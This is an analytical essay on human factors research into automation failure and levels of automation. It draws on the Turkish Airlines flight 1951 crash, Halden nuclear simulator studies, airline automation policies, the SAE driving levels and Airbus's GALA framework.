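Wickens himself has used a wider definition. In *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence* (2021), his examples of automation failure included a stuck hydraulic valve, software faults and automation that "fails to perform as the human expects". He may have meant a valve inside the automated equipment, but the last example has no such limit and would cover a crew who expected a procedure to continue and found that it had stopped. A defender of the model who used a wide definition for accidents and a narrow one for experiments could count the cases that support it and exclude those that don't. Nothing suggests that Wickens meant to do this, but researchers need to settle on one definition for the model before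 they see the results.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

Skraaning and Jamieson gave their main answer in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. They argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly, as a fault inside the automation, or too broadly, as anything it does that people don't expect. They examined several airline accidents, including the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, to show what a useful definition has to cover.

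The aircraft, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. Three pilots were in the cockpit: a captain who was also the instructor, a first officer gaining experience on the route, and an observing safety pilot (Lacagnina, 2010, *Automation at Odds*). The autopilot was steering the aircraft down a radio beam towards the runway, and the autothrottle was adjusting the engines to control speed.

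A radio altimeter measures height above the ground. The aircraft had two, and the left one went wrong at about 1,950 feet, according to Reuters' *NETHERLANDS* (2009). It gave a height of −8 feet. The official report, the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), sets out what followed:

1. The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter. It reduced the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown.
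2. The autopilot took its height from the right altimeter, which was working. It kept the aircraft on the beam, and as the speed fell it had to raise the nose further and further to do so.
3. Air traffic control had directed the aircraft to join the approach close to the runway, so it had to descend to the beam from above. That takes little thrust, so at first the idling engines looked normal. The steep descent also gave the crew more to do.
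4. The crew did not notice the loss of speed until the stick shaker went off at about 460 feet. This device shakes the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall, which means that the wings lose lift.
5. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took over. The autothrottle was still on and moved the levers back to idle. The pilots applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning began, when the aircraft had already stalled.

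The aircraft hit the ground about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine people died and 120 were injured. Lacagnina quotes the Board's conclusion that the accident resulted from "a convergence of circumstances".

Sidney Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the Board, treats the accident as an "automation surprise" and examines how training and manuals had left pilots with a mistaken idea of how the autothrottle worked. Pilots flying with the right-hand autopilot could easily assume that a fault in the left altimeter didn't matter.

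The autothrottle operated as designed throughout, so someone who defines the automation narrowly enough can claim that only a sensor failed. Skraaning and Jamieson reject that reading. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) also reject it in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule*, where they point out that operators care mainly about what automation does for them and regard any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as a failure of the automation.

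The accident is a good argument for a wider definition, but it is only a partial defense of the Halden experiment. Wickens and colleagues had already accepted that automation fails when it makes errors, and cutting the thrust at 1,950 feet was an error whatever caused it. The procedure system at Halden stopped because the plant was not ready for the next step, which was not a comparable error. To match flight 1951, an experimenter would have to give the system a false signal that the valve had closed and let it continue.

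### Three classes of failure

Skraaning and Jamieson divided the ways in which automation makes work difficult for people into three classes. Applied to the hospital, they look like this:

- Elementary failures are isolated faults within the automation, such as a loss of power, broken hardware or a programming error. An infusion pump loses power and stops.
- Systemic failures come from the way the automation works with the things around it. A sensor may supply false data, two automated systems may act against each other, or conditions may go beyond what the designers planned for. A temperature probe slips off a patient, and the hospital system starts to treat a chill that the patient doesn't have.
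- Breakdowns in human–automation interaction occur when the design doesn't suit the people who use it. The automation may have hidden modes or give misleading advice. The hospital system switches from adult to child doses, and the only sign is a small symbol in the corner of a screen.

They put slips and misconceptions by people and organisations, such as switching a system off by accident, in a separate group.

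Skraaning and Jamieson had the impression that experiments rely almost entirely on a sudden, unexplained loss of automation. The return-to-manual tests in the laboratory studies fit that description. If automation in working systems mostly fails in other ways, predictions of human performance that hold in those experiments might not hold in those systems.

The forecast could be wrong in either direction. A stopped pump sets off an alarm but a loose probe doesn't, so a nurse who leaves treatment to the machine could take a long time to notice the probe. That suggests a bigger penalty for a high degree of automation. But a nurse who treats the patient without the machine may read the same probe and make the same mistake, in which case the degree of automation makes no difference. Much depends on whether the person has another source of information. A pilot setting the thrust by hand on flight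 1951 would have had no reason to cut it in response to a reading of −8 feet, because the ground was plainly far below.

Kanaan and Donmez, who study driving, checked Skraaning and Jamieson's impression against their own field. They reviewed 164 studies and sorted 93 failure events into the classes. About 88 percent were breakdowns in interaction, in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used a systemic failure. Sudden loss of function therefore does not dominate driving research as Skraaning and Jamieson had supposed, and they acknowledged this in their rejoinder. Their broader complaint was still supported, because many of the driving studies used similar takeover scenarios and the type of failure that brought down flight 1951 hardly appeared.

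### Do the classes predict anything?

Loft welcomed the attempt to widen the definition but could not always tell the classes apart. He asked how a programming fault that produces inaccurate output, classed as an elementary failure, differs from misleading support, classed as a breakdown in interaction. He also asked how automation with hidden problems in its logic differs from automation with hidden modes. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that an elementary failure involves a loss of function, while a breakdown reflects a weakness in the design. Designers usually intend a hidden mode, even if it is unwise, but they don't intend a logic fault.

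That answer may help an engineer correct the design, but it is less useful for predicting what a pilot will do, because the pilot can't see what the designer intended. When an aircraft behaves strangely, the crew first have to stabilize it, often by switching the automation off, and can look for the cause later if there is time. The class of a failure may therefore be a poor guide to the crew's response, which can vary with how noticeable the failure is and how long they have to act.

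Loft's main criticism was that the classes don't indicate how operators will respond to each kind of failure, which people who design work need to know. He suggested separating the events that set off a failure, such as a faulty sensor, from the factors that affect how people cope, such as the display, the degree of automation and the training. Researchers could then vary one while holding the others constant. For flight 1951, they might give every crew the same false altimeter reading and vary only whether the autothrottle was on.

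Endsley also saw no evidence that people respond differently to the classification's 13 categories of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded that this evidence was missing. They had grouped the failures by mechanism to help experimenters build realistic scenarios, and had not tried to model the effects on people. Their classification therefore can't replace the lumberjack model for forecasting performance, but it can show where the model still needs testing.

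She also complained that it underplays design faults and puts too much blame on operators. Accidental deactivation, for example, is listed as a human slip, though a badly designed control may make the slip likely. She could not find excessive complexity in the automation's logic listed as a design failure. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had traced most of the slips to causes such as poor usability, inadequate training and heavy workload, and they reworded some entries to make this clearer.

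Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asked whether a systemic failure should be attributed to the automation at all, or to an organisation that never tested for the situation. After an accident, the term "automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance challenges" to the operator, and neither term makes it easy to hold a manufacturer or regulator responsible. Chiou suggested treating the classes of failure as labels that can overlap. This suits flight 1951, which Skraaning and Jamieson list in their rejoinder as both a systemic failure and a breakdown in interaction.

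Others wanted to broaden the subject or change its focus. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* placed failures within a whole system of people and machines. Randall Mumaw argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows what automation is doing, including when automation "performs as designed" and an accident still follows. If he is right, two aircraft with the same degree of automation could have very different safety records because only one makes mode changes obvious. Skraaning and Jamieson thought this focus too narrow and preferred to understand the recurring failures before choosing a remedy.

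They were just as wary of widening the definition. If every undesired outcome counts as an automation failure, two researchers reporting "failure performance" may be measuring different things, and readers can't tell whether their results conflict. This is a good reason to limit the classes. The lumberjack model has the same problem, since its fourth prediction is only as precise as the definition of "fails".

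### A tendency or a rule

Endsley criticized the Halden experiment's methods and also thought that Skraaning and Jamieson had misunderstood the lumberjack model. They treated a few contrary studies as enough to cast doubt on it. That would be reasonable, she wrote, if more automation always harmed people's response to failures. On her reading, more automation only makes such harm more likely, and the likelihood also depends on factors such as competing tasks, training and the display.

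Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the model makes universal predictions and can't be defended by adding conditions afterwards. Its defenders could either demonstrate the predicted effects in realistic settings or change the model.

Endsley's argument is the stronger one logically. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer even though most smokers never get it, and a small study that found no difference between smokers and nonsmokers would not disprove this. But a claim about probability needs evidence about rates. If eight crews are too few to refute the lumberjack model, a handful of crashes is also too few to confirm it. The critics can also fairly ask the model's defenders to include those conditions in the model.

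### What accidents can and cannot establish

Both sides draw on accidents, but for different purposes. Skraaning and Jamieson use them to find ways that automation fails, which they can reproduce in a simulator. Endsley uses them as evidence for the lumberjack model itself, writing that a large body of real-world cases shows the problem is not an artefact of the laboratory. Wickens and colleagues had made a milder version of this argument in 2020, noting that the factors in their model often appear as potential causes in accident and incident reports.

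Accidents establish that experienced professionals can lose track of what automation is doing, with fatal results. Small experiments can easily miss this. Suppose one crew in a hundred fails to recover from a certain fault. If eight crews each face it once in a simulator, there is about a 92 percent chance that all eight will recover. An accident report can document in detail a crew that did not recover, including the order of events and what the displays showed.

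Endsley's figures come from 26 aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected. She judged that 58 percent involved poor situation awareness or people being out of the loop, 27 percent involved confusion about the automation, and 36 percent involved difficulty in directing it. Some cases had more than one problem. The 36 percent figure can't be exact, because no whole number of cases out of 26 gives that percentage. Only two cases (8 percent) involved erroneous inputs to the automation, as on flight 1951. In 61 percent, complex logic led the automation to behave in ways that were unexpected or wrong for the situation.

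These percentages describe what goes wrong in accidents involving automation. They can't show that more automation makes accidents more likely, because Gawron's review, which the research organisation MITRE released, covers only "automation-induced accidents". It would exclude a crash in which the pilots flew by hand and lost track of their speed, as well as a flight on which the automation failed and the crew took over safely.

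The missing recoveries matter most, since the lumberjack model concerns how well people do once automation has failed. Some made-up numbers show how accident counts can mislead:

| | Less automated aircraft | More automated aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Automation failures | 100 | 1,000 |
| Crew recovers | 95 | 990 |
| Accidents | 5 | 10 |
| Share of failures that end in an accident | 5% | 1% |

The accident reports alone show twice as many accidents for the more automated aircraft. But its crews recover more reliably, which is the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. If the numbers of recoveries were different, the same 15 accidents could strongly support the prediction.

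The flight recorder from Flight 1951 showed that the same altimeter fault had occurred on two of the aircraft's earlier flights, both of which landed safely. Those crews had the same automation as the crew that crashed, so the degree of automation can't explain why the outcomes differed. The approach from above the beam, the training flight and the late thrust may all have contributed. The accident fits the lumberjack story well, because three pilots failed to watch a speed that a machine normally controls, but showing that the story is correct would require comparable flights with less automation.

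Hindsight is a further difficulty, which Dekker discusses at the start of his report on flight 1951. Investigators know how the flight ended and which reading mattered. Almost any crew that overlooks a fatal loss of speed will seem afterwards to have had poor situation awareness. Endsley's 58 percent is therefore partly another way of saying that crews missed something important. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring awareness before the failure, when nobody knows which crews will cope.

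Endsley also argued that events had borne out the model's predictions, because crashes were occurring in cars that steer and control their own speed, while automation that helps drivers stay aware of their surroundings had produced benefits. Together, these observations come closer to a test of the model because they contrast automation of later stages with automation of earlier ones. But the crashes and benefits are not measurements of the same thing, so researchers would need crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads to compare the systems. To test the prediction about failures, they would also need to know how often each system failed.

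In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson found a shared view that the failures in experiments lack variety and don't represent what operators meet at work, that systemic failures need more study, and that reports from operating experience are a good place to look for them. None of the 15 commentaries defended the usual practice. Loft criticized his own work and that of others for generally making automation fail at random, so that participants can learn only how often it fails. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on the circumstances, and experienced people could often predict when they would need to step in.

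They disagreed about whether existing models are mature enough to apply to working systems. Xing and Hughes Green, writing about nuclear regulation, shared the concern that results from simple laboratory tasks "generally do not predict human performance with automation" in complex process control. Endsley thought the accidents and the laboratory studies together were already enough evidence that the models could be applied.

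Flight recorders could supply some of the missing comparisons. An airline could search its records for every approach on which a radio altimeter gave a false height, including recoveries and uneventful approaches as well as accidents, and compare how much speed the aircraft lost with the autothrottle on and off. The fault would be the same in both groups. As with driving records, the researchers would have to allow for when people choose to use the automation. They would also need to analyse separately the approaches on which the false reading never reached the autothrottle, because the automation had not failed on those.

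## Whether working systems can be assigned a level

A researcher comparing landing approaches with the autothrottle on and off can read the setting from the flight recorder. For most comparisons, someone has to judge how automated a control room, cockpit or car is, and a forecast based on the assigned level can't be more reliable than that judgement.

Jamieson and Skraaning wrote in 2018 that assigning levels in the process industries is "a speculative endeavour". Mistakes in assigning levels make forecasts less accurate. Suppose the more automated of two designs leads to worse failure performance in 80 percent of cases. An analyst who always ranks the designs correctly will make the right forecast 80 percent of the time. If the analyst ranks them correctly only three times in four, and the mistakes are random, the forecast will be right 65 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). An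 analyst who can't tell which design is more automated will do no better than chance.

### Six scenarios in a nuclear simulator

Their main evidence is an experiment that Halden researchers ran in 1998. The experimenters assumed that the level of automation in a working plant can't be separated from the job, so running the same scenario with more and less automation would give artificial results. They instead looked for realistic scenarios that already involved a lot of automation or very little, and that were either complex or simple. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six scenarios and classed each as high or low in automation.

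This made the scenarios realistic but the results hard to interpret. If operators did worse in a highly automated scenario, the cause might be the automation or the scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the data years later, got ambiguous results, and began to wonder whether the three specialists had classified the scenarios correctly.

They tried to check this using records of what the simulated plant's five kinds of automatic devices had done. Controllers regulated things like temperature and pressure, and programs switched groups of components on or off in a set order. Limitations kept the plant within its operating values, protections kept it within its safety limits, and interlocks blocked actions that would be dangerous at the time. For each scenario, the researchers had information on how many devices of each kind were involved, how long they were active, and how often operators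 did something by hand instead.

They combined these figures into several indexes of automation. One index was the number of automatic actions minus the number of manual ones. Another used durations instead of counts. Others mixed counts and durations, ignored manual work, or treated each kind of device separately.

Two sensible indexes can easily disagree, because a protection may act for a second while a controller runs for an hour. Here are two made-up scenarios:

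| | Scenario P | Scenario Q |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic actions | 12 | 5 |
| Manual actions | 3 | 2 |
| Minutes of automatic activity | 10 | 40 |
| Minutes of manual work | 5 | 10 |
| Index by count | 12 − 3 = 9 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Index by duration | 10 − 5 = 5 | 40 − 10 = 30 |

Scenario P is more automated by count, but scenario Q is more automated by duration. The definition of a level does not specify which index to use.

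Jamieson and Skraaning could not reproduce the specialists' classification of the scenarios, and they found that almost any classification was possible, depending on the index. In what they called a pessimistic interpretation, the level of automation and the work seem inseparable in real life. They asked whether the level of automation is an abstraction with no basis in reality.

This result is weaker evidence against levels than it may seem. Six scenarios can be classed as high or low in only 64 ways, and an analyst with five or more measures that don't duplicate one another can produce all 64 by choosing the weights and the cut-off, even if the scenarios have real levels. The indexes Jamieson and Skraaning describe were more constrained, since automatic activity raised the score and manual work lowered it. But with so few scenarios and so many possible formulas, Jamieson and Skraaning were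 likely to find formulas that classed the scenarios differently.

The indexes also didn't measure how much authority the human kept. A record that a controller ran for 40 minutes doesn't show whether an operator had to approve its actions. The specialists may have taken this into account, or their classifications may have been wrong. The experiment can't show which, because the three specialists worked as a team. If two teams had classified the same scenarios separately, we would know whether trained people agree, and a model that predicts performance from levels depends most on that agreement.

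### Ranking versions of one system

Defenders of the types-and-levels model can reply that its rules for degree of automation compare only designs that are otherwise equal, which is a stronger argument than any complaint about the indexes. The rules don't rank whole scenarios such as a reactor start-up and a pump failure, which differ in more than their automation. The 2014 meta-analysis followed this restriction by ranking conditions only within each experiment.

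Jamieson and Skraaning had little difficulty making that kind of ranking themselves. For the two Halden experiments on computerised procedures, they profiled each version of the procedure system using the four stages of the 2000 model and an engineering standard on what such systems can do, then ranked the versions. The plant was as complex as in 1998, but here they were comparing versions of one system.

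This answer defends the model but limits where it applies. Engineers who add automated procedures to an existing control room are in roughly the position the model assumes, and can rank the new arrangement above the old one. When engineers design a control room in which one crew runs several reactors, the crew's tasks change along with the automation. The engineers can still say that the machine does more, but a forecast that holds only if everything else stays the same may be of little use for predicting how the new crew will perform. The assumption behind the 1998 experiment was too broad, but it does fit many real projects.

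### Airlines that gave up their levels

Airlines have tried out levels of automation on a much larger scale than any laboratory. Many have a written policy on how pilots should use automation, and some of these policies defined ordered levels. The best account of what happened to those policies is in the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The group advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its members came from the FAA, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities.

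The group found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels in a simple hierarchy. After training pilots on these definitions and using them in service, several concluded that the definitions were based on "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can independently select the autopilot, the autothrottle, the flight management system and the flight director, which shows them how to steer. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

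If each of these four features is either on or off, there are 16 combinations and 120 ways to pair them. In 65 of the pairs, one combination has everything the other has and something more, so it is clearly more automated. In the other 55, each combination has a feature the other lacks. For example, one may have an autopilot but no autothrottle, and the other the reverse. A scale of levels still has to rank these pairs or treat them as ties. Real autopilots are even harder to rank because each has several modes.

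The four-stage model solves part of this problem. A flight director helps select an action and an autopilot carries it out, so they belong to different stages. But an autopilot and an autothrottle both carry out actions, one for steering and one for speed, so an analyst needs a separate profile for each function to tell them apart. These profiles remove the simplicity that made levels attractive to the airlines.

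Which automatic features are on can matter a great deal when something goes wrong. Some airlines told confused pilots to switch off all the automation and fly manually. The group thought this might be too simple, since in some aircraft and situations it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on. But on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the crew needed to disconnect the automatic thrust. A rule to go down one level would not help pilots unless it also specified which feature to disconnect.

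Kathy Abbott of the FAA, who had co-chaired the group, wrote about the same experience in *Some lessons learned about pilots and flight deck automated systems* (2014). She considered levels useful for communicating ideas about automated systems but hard to put into practice, and added that the airlines kept rigid definitions only for the highest level, with everything on, and the lowest, with everything off. ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, later pointed out that the old policies had concentrated on the automated systems or specified levels, and advised that pilots should treat automation as a tool for managing the flight path.

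The airlines' experience is limited evidence against levels. The 2013 finding rests on interviews and other references, and the only count of the airlines is "several". Their levels were also instructions to pilots about which features to use, so the airlines were rejecting a prescription. Nobody checked whether crews who flew at a higher level coped worse with failures.

On that question, the same report slightly supports the opposite view. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group wrote that a highly automated airliner may be easier to fly than older types in normal operations but is sometimes harder to fly when conditions are not normal. One airline had its pilots fly precision approaches by hand, with guidance projected in front of them, instead of letting the aircraft land itself. In its experience, the pilots were more engaged and readier to break off a difficult landing. These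 are impressions rather than measurements, but they match what the lumberjack model would predict. People who can't rank 16 combinations by level may still be able to compare an automatic landing with a manual one.

Jamieson and Skraaning offer a second case of practitioners rejecting levels, from the oil industry. In September 2014 the Society of Petroleum Engineers held a workshop on automating drilling. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, described the 1978 scale and the levels that Endsley and Kaber published in 1999. He said the society's technical section on drilling automation had been reviewing the idea at its previous five or six meetings, then asked whether anyone at the workshop found it useful. Nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was there, was so surprised that he stood up to check that he had understood. Chapman replied that the concept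 was an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

This is an anecdote told by someone arguing for one side. The people who stayed silent may have included some who had never tried the idea as well as some who had tried it and given up. The five or six meetings are stronger evidence because they suggest that some drilling engineers seriously considered using levels, but there is no record here of what they tried to do with them.

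### The driving levels

Kaber, according to Jamieson and Skraaning, took SAE International's adoption of a scale for cars as evidence that such schemes are useful, though he also called the standard a social construct and wanted to rework its levels. The scale has since spread widely. Butcher (2021), in *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions*, calls the standard the industry's reference for driving automation.

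The current version of SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is intended to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". Its four stated purposes are to clarify the driver's role, help settle what a law or regulation covers, provide a framework for technical specifications, and make communication clearer and quicker. They do not include predicting how drivers will perform.

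To find the level of a feature, an analyst asks five things about it:

1. Does it control either steering or speed?
2. Does it control both at once?
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to what happens there?
4. Does it also deal with failures, or with leaving the conditions it was designed for?
5. Does it work only under certain conditions?

Two engineers with the same documents should usually agree on a car's level. They need the documents because, as SAE International notes, the information "cannot be empirically derived". The manufacturer sets the level through its design and its instructions to the user. A car that steers itself faultlessly for an hour could be at Level 2 or Level 4, depending on whether the manufacturer expects the driver to supervise.

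The driver's role is likewise defined by what the driver is expected to do. In SAE International's example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, and stops watching the road still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". This definition is useful for deciding who was responsible for a crash, but predicting a crash requires knowing whether the driver is actually watching the road.

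The scale also leaves out equipment that matters for safety. It covers only features that do part of the driving on a sustained basis, so it excludes warning systems and features that intervene briefly, such as automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and lane keeping assistance. Two Level 2 cars may therefore have very different crash records because only one brakes automatically for pedestrians. Jamieson and Skraaning criticised the same exclusions in the 2016 edition and doubted that such an abstraction could be an effective framework for specifying and regulating designs.

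A higher level number does not always mean a greater degree of automation. Anyone in the car is a passenger while a Level 4 or Level 5 feature is engaged. A Level 5 feature works wherever a human could drive, while a Level 4 feature may work only on motorways or in one city district. During a motorway trip, the person inside has no more to do with one than with the other, so a ranking by degree of automation would not separate them.

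SAE International and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, prepared the 2021 edition together. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main changes included a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. That edition was still in force in 2026, and the entry for ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) has the same scope and exclusions. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project listing by the German standards body, shows that work on a successor began in August 2023 and that the planned document has a committee-draft number. The stated purposes of the levels remain in effect until the successor replaces the 2021 edition.

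### What wide adoption shows

People adopt a common vocabulary because it saves them trouble. When a regulator writes a rule for Level 3 cars, manufacturers know which cars it covers. The levels would be just as useful for this even if drivers took over equally well at every level.

ISO's working draft *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems* takes its definition of an automated driving system from the levels standard, then recommends how to assess the safety of such systems once they are on the road. An assessor can use the levels to identify which vehicles to study, but has to assess their safety separately.

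To test whether the levels predict human performance, researchers could measure how quickly drivers take over in many different cars, and compare the differences between levels with the differences among cars at the same level. If takeovers took 2 to 8 seconds in various Level 2 cars and 3 to 9 seconds in various Level 3 cars, knowing a car's level would do little to help predict takeover time. Wide adoption of the levels would make such a study easier to organise, because the cars already have labels, but it isn't evidence that the levels predict performance.

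*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use the driving levels. It draws on media coverage, owners' manuals and a three-hour workshop with seven experts from universities and research institutes, vehicle makers, suppliers and public bodies. Manufacturers use the levels in marketing and to set rough goals for a new model, but switch to naming specific features once development begins. Policymakers explain automation to the public by level, then write rules about particular features and requirements. The manuals the researchers checked for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, don't use the levels.

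Seven volunteers at one European workshop can't represent an industry, but the pattern closely resembles what Abbott described in aviation, where levels helped people talk about automation but were less useful for detailed decisions.

The levels can cause confusion even in communication. Kim and colleagues point out that the levels in the standard are formally nominal, meaning that they name different kinds of thing, like blood groups, but people commonly read them as steps on a scale. Some suppliers now advertise "Level 2+" systems, a term that makes sense only on a scale. If the levels really are nominal, their success in communication is not evidence for the lumberjack model, which requires that systems can be ordered from less to more automated.

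The paper also gives a small example of how hard classification can be. Kim and colleagues write that the standard puts both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance at Level 1, but SAE International names lane keeping assistance among the features it excludes. Kim and colleagues describe a system that keeps the car centred in its lane, which would qualify for Level 1 if it did so continuously, so the disagreement may be over the name. A researcher who collected studies of "lane keeping assistance" could still end up with two different kinds of automation under one label. Kim and colleagues cite 2023 work by Parker and others, which found that inconsistent descriptions of how automation functions can keep even researchers from working out the level in a study.

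They would like a future scheme to describe what the system can do, and where, separately from what the human has to do. They also suggest dropping the numbers, but admit that a clearly better taxonomy will be hard to produce.

### Levels as a design tool

At least one large manufacturer has kept levels after considering the criticisms. In *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), from the human factors team at Airbus Defence and Space, agree that even experts struggle to assign levels under some existing schemes, and that it is hard to determine how people and automation will perform together at each level.

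They carry on because engineers who design an interface have to decide what the person does, what the machine does and how each depends on the other, and need a way to record those decisions.

The Airbus scheme keeps the four stages of the 2000 model and gives each one six levels, from 0 for no support to 5 for fully automated. A decision tree and a set of questions help the analyst choose a level. Ruscio and colleagues apply the scheme to an arrival manager, a tool that works out the landing order of aircraft and advises the air traffic controller. They rate the tool at level 3 for acquiring information, 5 for analysing it, 2 for selecting an action and 0 for carrying it out, since the controller still instructs the pilots.

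Even in this worked example, where Ruscio and colleagues choose level 5, another analyst could reasonably choose level 4. Of the two levels, only level 4 lets the controller see the criteria used in the analysis, and neither lets the controller change them. Ruscio and colleagues explain their choice by saying that the tool informs the controller of the results, but that doesn't settle whether the controller can see the criteria.

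When they published the scheme, its validation was still under way, and one of the aims was to improve predictions of performance with empirical data. A first step would be to have analysts classify the same systems separately and to correct their agreement for luck. If two analysts each call half of the systems highly automated, they will agree on about 50 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 75 percent, they have covered half the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

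kappa = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

Kappa is a standard measure of agreement, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A high value would show that analysts can use the scheme consistently. Airbus would then need to test the systems with operators, in normal use and after failures, to learn whether the levels predict human performance.
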